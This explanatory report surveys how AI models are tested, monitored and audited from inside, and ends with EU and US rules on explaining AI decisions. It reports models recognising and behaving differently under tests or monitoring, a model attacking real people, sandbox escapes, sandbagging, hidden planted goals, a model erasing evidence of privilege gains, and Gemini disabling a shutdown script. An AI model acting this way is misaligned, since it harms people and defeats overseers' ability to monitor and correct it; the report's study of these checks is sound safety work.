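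Models now often recognize when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without being convinced of it or behaving differently.

Anthropic tried to count only the cases where a model's recognition that it was being tested affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of test awareness were connected to a particular choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6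 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Take the worst case, in which a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but may do so whenever it doesn't. Then the tests it recognised provide no information about its behaviour in real use, and n in the formula should include only the others. For 3,000 tests without a failure:

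| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 43% | 1,710 | 0.18% | about 1,800 |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| All | 0 | None | No limit |

At 43% an assessor could make up for the modest damage with more tests, but at 96% it would take 75,000 tests to restore the original bound. In practice nobody knows exactly which tests to leave out, because models don't always mention their suspicions, as Anthropic noted about Mythos 5 in June 2026.

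The worst case may be far too pessimistic. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reported how often the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice, but barely estimated the direction or size of the effect on its behaviour. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might remark on the artificial setting without changing its behaviour.

A model that thinks it is being tested might also behave worse. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers recreated the July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. This reasoning doesn't seem to excuse the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found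 similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because in the original incident the model reasoned the same way about people who were real.

These uncertainties complicate some encouraging results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. But its outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

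Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall from 39%. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 had almost the same rate in the sandbox, even though the newer model had a higher awareness score in the audit. This is slight evidence against recognition as the main cause, but it is far from conclusive because the rates and awareness scores come from different tests.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

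Developers combine many such results into a general judgement about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to cause harm undetected), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that people and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

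Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

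It makes sense that limited capability carried most of the weight. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is both able and inclined to cause one. If a model can't carry out a long, complicated plan, it can't do so in real use either, whatever it makes of the test. Its inclinations are much harder to establish, because good behaviour in a test could come from good training or from recognising the test. (A model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, so capability tests are not immune.)

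Arguments based on what a model can't do stop holding as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The tasks included some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably, partly because of its results on a more open-ended task and partly because of background information on trends. By November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 substantially better at tasks with checkable answers than a model released only about two months earlier. Assessors who rely on what a model can't do will need harder tests each time, and eventually there may be little left that it can't do.

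Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report and ran no new tests on the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### What can be said for outside testing

Despite these problems, there is a strong case for making outside testing the main source of evidence about AI systems, because it measures what people care about, as the lithium trials did. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's files wants to know how often it will damage them, and a count of damaged files in realistic trials is more direct evidence of this than any theory of how the agent works.

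Testing also works on any model, including ones whose weights the developer keeps secret and ones built in ways that nobody has studied. AISI has worked on more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Others can repeat the tests because they don't depend on one company's methods for reading its own models. For example, AISI and Anthropic both investigated the July incident and published their findings on the same day.

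But repeating a test requires access, and the developer decides who gets it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the September 2026 release was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. METR did assess the model, but it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, along with background information on trends (METR, 2026). It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. This assessment is better than the developer's word alone, but it falls well short of an independent replication.

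Tests can also lose their value if developers train models on material too similar to them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that a company's good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the model to game them. Cotra also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A second laboratory that repeats a flawed test will get the same flawed result, so independent assessors are most useful when they can design their own tests and keep them private.

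### Bringing tests closer to real use

One remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognise, by using real tasks, ordinary files and believable mistakes. This will probably be difficult, given AISI's figure of 96%. Realistic tests also carry risks. In its July exercise, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time, and this allowed the model to affect real people. AISI no longer does this as standard, so its tests are safer but a little less like the conditions in which agents work.

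Assessors can also accept that models will recognise tests, and check whether this changes how they behave. A model has what Cheema calls "evaluation invariance" if it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Assessors could give a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If it deletes files it shouldn't touch in 5% of runs either way, awareness of the test is probably not distorting that result much. If the rate is 1% with the signs and 5% without them, the ordinary test score is too favourable. The comparison still depends on the disguised version being convincing.

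The most direct remedy is to watch the model in use. Developers and companies commonly have one model review the actions of another, and sometimes its written reasoning, for mistakes or unauthorised actions. Real use offers far more cases than any test, and they are the right kind of cases. If a monitor detects a share s of failures and finds none in n uses, the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

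Even if a monitor caught only a tenth of failures, a million uses without an alarm would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 / (0.1 × 1,000,000), or 30 failures per million uses. That is more than 30 times lower than the bound from 3,000 tests without a failure.

It is hard to measure how reliably a monitor catches failures. Assessors can plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in Claude Code, but real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

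Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how a monitor can miss things. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A better reviewer would not have caught the fourth incident in the first search, because the transcripts containing it were not scanned.

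Monitors may also have less evidence to work with in future. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One such property is models' need to write out their reasoning on hard problems, where a monitor can read it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, which would make the record from monitored use too favourable, like the results of a test the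 model recognises.

Monitoring after the fact also detects a failure only once it has happened. That may be acceptable for a damaged file or a badly worded email, since the developer can correct the model and the user can recover. But when a failure would be irreversible, assessors need some idea of how the model would behave in situations that have not yet appeared in any test or log.

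## What can experts learn by looking inside a model?

A developer can record everything that happens inside an LLM. Software can save the numbers that each layer produces for each token, called activations, then change them and run the model again. If assessors could identify a model's goals from its activations, they might discover a dangerous tendency before it could affect the model's behavior. But activations have no labels to show what they represent, and a large model produces an enormous number of them.

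### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for one property in an activation. To build one for dishonesty, researchers record a model's activations while it gives answers they know to be honest or dishonest. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

is high for the dishonest answers and low for the honest ones. Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the activation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called probes a "really boring technique" that works.

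Even a good probe can raise mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is dishonest, then out of a million answers it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged answers are dishonest.

A probe also shows only that an activation contains some information, which the model may not use. To find out what the model uses, researchers change an activation and see whether the answer changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain the standard method, *activation patching*, with two landmarks:

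1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the one saved from the same layer of the first run.

In one example, copying the layer-20 activation at "Tower" makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris. This shows that the activation was enough to produce "Paris" in that sentence.

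The experiment doesn't prove that the activation means "Paris". When the software translated it into the model's vocabulary, "France" came first and "Paris" third. The activation might contain the city, or it might only identify the Eiffel Tower, with later layers supplying the location. Researchers could test this by patching the activation into a sentence about when the Colosseum was completed and checking whether the model answers 1889. The model may also store the same information elsewhere. One pair of prompts is weak evidence about others, so researchers usually repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs.

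### Features and the paths between them

Patching can show that a place in the network matters, but researchers still have to work out what it holds. Individual neurons are a poor guide, because most respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₙ and rebuilds each activation h as a weighted sum of them:

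h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Training penalises the SAE both for errors and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the weights a₁ to aₙ are zero for any given activation. The directions, called *features*, often correspond to something a person can name. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company had mapped more than 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. When researchers strengthened Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

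A feature gets its name after it has been found, when a person or another model looks at the texts where it is most active and describes what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this label may only describe something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to, in which case the label can fail on new texts.

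*Attribution graphs* connect features into a path from the prompt to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test. But each graph takes a lot of human work. Researchers also draw it from a more readable substitute for the model, so it can mislead them wherever the substitute works differently.

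### Searching for a planted objective

To measure whether these tools help in an audit, researchers need models whose hidden behavior they already know. In 2025, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that told people to see a doctor. Anthropic then taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

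*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how four teams investigated a model without knowing its secret. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the secret, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

This is weak evidence, because only one team lost and the winners had two advantages at once. Later work suggests that the training data mattered more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the data. SAEs had helped automated auditors only when researchers trained the SAEs on documents that included the invented study, so they may mainly have been an indirect way to search those documents. In a real audit, there may be no incriminating document to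 find.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which uses two more copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. At 13% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But real auditors would have no known answer to check the ten reports against, so they would also have to work out which one was right.

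The descriptions also varied by layer. Just before the middle of the model, they mentioned reward models and sometimes named the Oxford study. Two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the secret wouldn't know which layer to read.

### Innocent models and better prompts

All four teams in the 2025 experiment were investigating a model that had a problem, but real assessors also have to recognize models that don't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but some of the five had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

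A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the two sandbaggers and classified only one of the five models correctly. It labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the real ones. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them.

The team judged two models correctly once it could also train them. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. One team and five models can't show how often experts would fail, and the first team had set out to fool them. But the result shows that experts with access to a model's internals can still accuse the wrong models.

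Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right with some of the tools:

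| Tool available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked from outside the model being studied, and a second AI model generated many different prompts for them. When the agent had to use the same techniques without the second model, it did no better than with chat alone.

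Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. In this case, the direction was calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Models steered this way often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Other internal tools helped with some models. One model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a version of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about its activations. But it succeeded in 15 by writing the start of the model's replies. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with the internal tools than with chat alone.

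However, planted secrets may favour outside methods. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a strong correlation (ρ = 0.79) between how readily a model described its own planted bias and how well auditors could find that bias from outside. A model that developed a bad motive without anyone planting it might not describe it so readily.

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic has also used NLAs to audit models before release, without knowing in advance what problems the models had. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that descriptions of the activations mentioned the foreign language well before the model wrote any of it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. They suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English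 but paired with answers still in the original language. This is the best evidence that NLAs are useful, because the researchers could confirm the fault in the data, whether or not every description was accurate.

In another case, the user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone, which they could not have determined from the transcript alone.

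A model's motives are harder to confirm than its calculations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. NLAs described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. That seems plausible, but there was no faulty file to confirm it, unlike in the language-switching case. During the training of Opus 4.8, researchers also used NLAs to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

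Changing activations can also help researchers test models that recognise when they are being evaluated. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This was a good reason to distrust the perfect score. But 8% may not be the right figure for real use, because changing activations can also produce behaviour that the unaltered model would not show, such as the false confessions in AuditBench.

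### Who gets to look inside

In January 2024, outside assessors of the leading models could do little more than send prompts and read whatever documentation the developer provided. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was not enough. They distinguished several kinds of access:

| Access | What the assessor can use |
|---|---|
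| Black-box | The model's answers to any prompt |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities |
| White-box | The weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box tests are not enough. There are far too many possible prompts to try, so the tests can miss a failure that only an unusual prompt triggers. The tests also can't show whether a safe answer comes from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them. To keep the weights from leaking, Casper and colleagues suggested letting assessors run any analysis they liked on the model without being able to copy its weights.

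*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, with the advantage that it carries less risk than deeper access.

The experiments since then mostly support Casper and colleagues, but other kinds of extra access were often more useful than access to activations. Permission to train the models helped most in the sandbagging game, and access to the training data helped most in the search for the planted objective. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let their AI auditors search only the pre-training documents, the auditors often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA was almost a distraction.

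Some assessors have since obtained more access. METR's access to Anthropic's internal risk report, for example, counts as outside-the-box access. But Anthropic itself conducted the NLA audits of Claude described above. It has released trained NLAs for several open models, so outside researchers can try the method on those.

### Experts misread these tools too

Better access doesn't help if assessors misinterpret what they find. Lincroft and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues on machine-learning practitioners who used interpretability tools in their work. The practitioners trusted the outputs too much and applied them to questions the methods couldn't answer. Most research of this kind concerns older tools that estimate how much each part of an input mattered to a prediction, so its findings may not fully apply to LLMs.

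The field's history gives reason for caution, though. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's output, and they often look sensible. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), describe a test in which such maps barely changed after researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. They also describe a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence but responded most strongly to other kinds when tested on a different collection of text.

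Descriptions in plain English may be even easier to over-interpret. One NLA description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the model's input text. Researchers can catch such errors by looking at the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model "believed" in the same way.

Šekrst and Geld make the more basic objection that training tests only whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, and a false description can pass that test. For example, if everyone in an office calls a very tall man "Tiny", they all know who is meant even though the nickname is inaccurate.

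Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, give this objection some support. As training went on, the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model was solving maths problems. Rewarding true statements briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

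Anthropic recommends reading NLA descriptions for their themes rather than for individual claims, and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Much of the public may never hear this advice. Šekrst and Geld note that news reports soon presented the tool as revealing the actual thoughts of AI models.

### Will interpretability become reliable enough?

Amodei is the most hopeful. Amodei's essay compares judging a model by its behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. It describes a future "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a good chance of revealing whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and Amodei would bet strongly on this arriving within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A success rate of 12% to 15% on one planted motive is far short of that. There are still years left for the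 longer forecast to come true, and finding the untranslated answers is the right kind of progress.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doubts that any current line of research will make it possible to judge superintelligent systems reliably, from inside or outside, but still considers interpretability worth investing in. One difficulty is proving that a model is not deceptive, since researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda therefore recommends combining many imperfect methods, which helps most if they fail in different ways. If outside tests miss 20% of dangerous models and internal tools miss 50%, using both misses only 10% when their errors are independent, but could miss 20% when the same models fool both.

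Combining evidence from inside and outside a model can still mislead experts. In the sandbagging game, harmless models had odd habits that made both their transcripts and their activations look suspicious. The combination was more useful in the case of the rigged calculator, where two internal methods helped explain behaviour that researchers had first noticed from outside.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped making it their main goal to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed a model's activations, which proved a poor guide to how useful the SAEs were. For example, the team had expected probes based on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't.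 The team now starts with a specific problem and tries the simplest method first.

In one investigation, Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal workings.

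On this view, partial understanding aimed at particular problems should be useful sooner than a complete account. AuditBench fits this view well, since fairly simple methods that work from outside the model did best. NLAs are a complicated new method, but they succeeded at a task where SAEs had not, which is the kind of evidence the team asks for. One critic replied that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries. The team accepts that some researchers should keep doing more open-ended work.

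Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that attempts to explain models neuron by neuron will fail. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. A model whose weights fill terabytes probably can't be reduced to a paragraph without losing the unusual cases where much of the danger lies. They wrote in 2025 that the returns from this approach had been "roughly nonexistent", and they would rather study patterns across many neurons.

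Finding the untranslated training data was a useful result, so that verdict now looks too harsh. However, NLAs describe a whole activation rather than single neurons, and steering also works on broad patterns, so these successes are partly the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott favour. Their argument about size is strongest against attempts to explain a model completely. The answer to a single question, such as why a model keeps switching to Russian, may fit in a sentence.

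Their concern about unusual cases is harder to answer. Bazzani and Mossing report a 2026 finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Assessors need such predictions for situations they can't safely test.

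## What does the law require people to understand?

Nobody can yet explain most LLM outputs mechanistically, so a law that required such explanations would in effect ban LLMs from the uses it covered. The main European and American rules require much less. They set different requirements for different people, and mostly measure understanding by what it lets each person do.

| Who | Rule | What they should be able to do | Closest level |
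|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use AI | EU AI Act, Article 4 | Use AI in an informed way | Rules of use and a functional model |
| An organisation using a high-risk system | Article 13 | Interpret outputs and use them properly | Functional model |
| The person overseeing that system | Articles 14 and 26 | Notice faults, overrule or stop it | Functional model |
| Someone affected by a decision | EU data protection law and Article 86 | Contest the decision | A simple structural account of one decision |
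| A US health professional | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Review the basis of a recommendation | Some of a structural model |

### Staff who use AI at work

The AI Act places its duties on organisations. A *provider* develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a *deployer* uses one in its work. Article 4 requires both to address their staff's AI literacy. The Act defines this literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition, as quoted by RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, doesn't mention how AI works.

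The European Commission's guidance went a little further. According to the National Law Review, the Commission advised organisations in a May 2025 Q&A to give staff a general understanding of AI that covers the question "How does it work?" The Commission didn't say how detailed the answer should be, but it warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

The duty has since become weaker. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and states that organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Its preamble lists the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.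 The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The change is smaller than it looks because the old wording already allowed for best efforts, but the new wording removes the standard an authority could have used to call a course inadequate. An employer whose staff attend a course and learn nothing has arguably complied. Experiments have found that short lessons have little effect, so employers would have struggled to meet a duty to achieve results. But if they only have to make an effort, the main result may be records of attendance.

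### Which rules apply now

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in the weaker form |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
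| The same articles, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not postponed |

Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that enforcement of the literacy duty began on 2 August 2026.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore keep selling a hiring tool released in November 2027 without meeting the new requirements, if it leaves the tool unchanged. Replacing the tool's LLM would probably count as a significant change, which gives the company a reason to keep an old model.

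Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only postponed the problem. That seems right about the postponed articles, because their main requirements for users and overseers will be much the same when they take effect. The change to Article 4 is real, though modest.

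### What overseers need to know

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply instructions that let deployers "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people and information about its training data.

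The Act's binding article contains no general duty to teach deployers about a model's internals, and it requires information for explaining an output only "where applicable". The preamble goes further. The copy of Recital 72 on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for designs that enable deployers to understand how a system works, but recitals only help to interpret a law.

An accuracy figure is much more useful for a tool that ranks job applicants, which the provider can test on that task, than for a general-purpose chatbot, whose error rate depends on what people ask. Most office uses of chatbots are not high-risk, so Article 13 doesn't cover them. If a company turns a chatbot into a hiring tool, it may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and would then have to write the instructions itself.

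Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to detect anomalies, interpret outputs, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine), override the system and stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the July 2026 text, which keeps this wording. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Someone with more expertise can use the logs to investigate later, so the overseer can recognise a problem without having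 to work out its cause. Emergency procedures at nuclear plants divide the work in a similar way.

### What a refused customer can demand

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

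In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in this case (C-203/22) that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because these are not concise and intelligible. The right exists so that people can challenge the decision. Someone given a page of coefficients could recalculate the score but might not be able to tell whether a wrong address or a low income caused the refusal.

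The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to Woodward's view that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on. It also makes the duty feasible for opaque models, because a company can test how the result changes without looking inside the model. For example, a lender that uses an LLM to assess applications could run a refused application 20 times as submitted and 20 times with the income raised by €300. If the model refuses 18 of the first set and 3 of the second, income matters a great deal in this case.

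Asking the LLM for its reasons would be easier, but probably wouldn't satisfy the ruling, since its explanation may not match the procedure it used.

Explanations based on different data have a weakness too, because several changes might each have reversed the decision and the company can choose which to mention. It might tell a customer that a higher income would have helped but leave out that a different postcode would have helped too. If the company claims trade secrecy, the ruling offers some protection by requiring it to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An expert can therefore examine details that the customer can't, but the customer still has to suspect that something is missing.

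Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to many decisions in which a person makes the final choice. The GDPR right in the Austrian case depends on automated decision-making, while Article 86 covers decisions that seriously affect someone and are made "on the basis of the output" of most kinds of high-risk system. The affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a rejected job applicant could learn that an AI system ranked the applications and a manager interviewed only the top ten. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, and the GDPR ruling suggests that courts may agree.

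It is unclear how much effect Article 86 will have at first. According to an Austrian consumer manual from the Sozialministerium (2025), the article applies from 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not change that date. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and the rules that contain the definition don't apply until December 2027. Courts may have to decide whether the right has any force before then. The exemption for older systems may limit it afterwards.

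### A doctor who can check, or a regulator who does

US law lets some clinical software avoid official review if health professionals can check its recommendations for themselves. Under a provision that Congress passed in 2016, such software is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it as one. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images, so a program that reads mammograms is still a device, no matter how well its results are explained.

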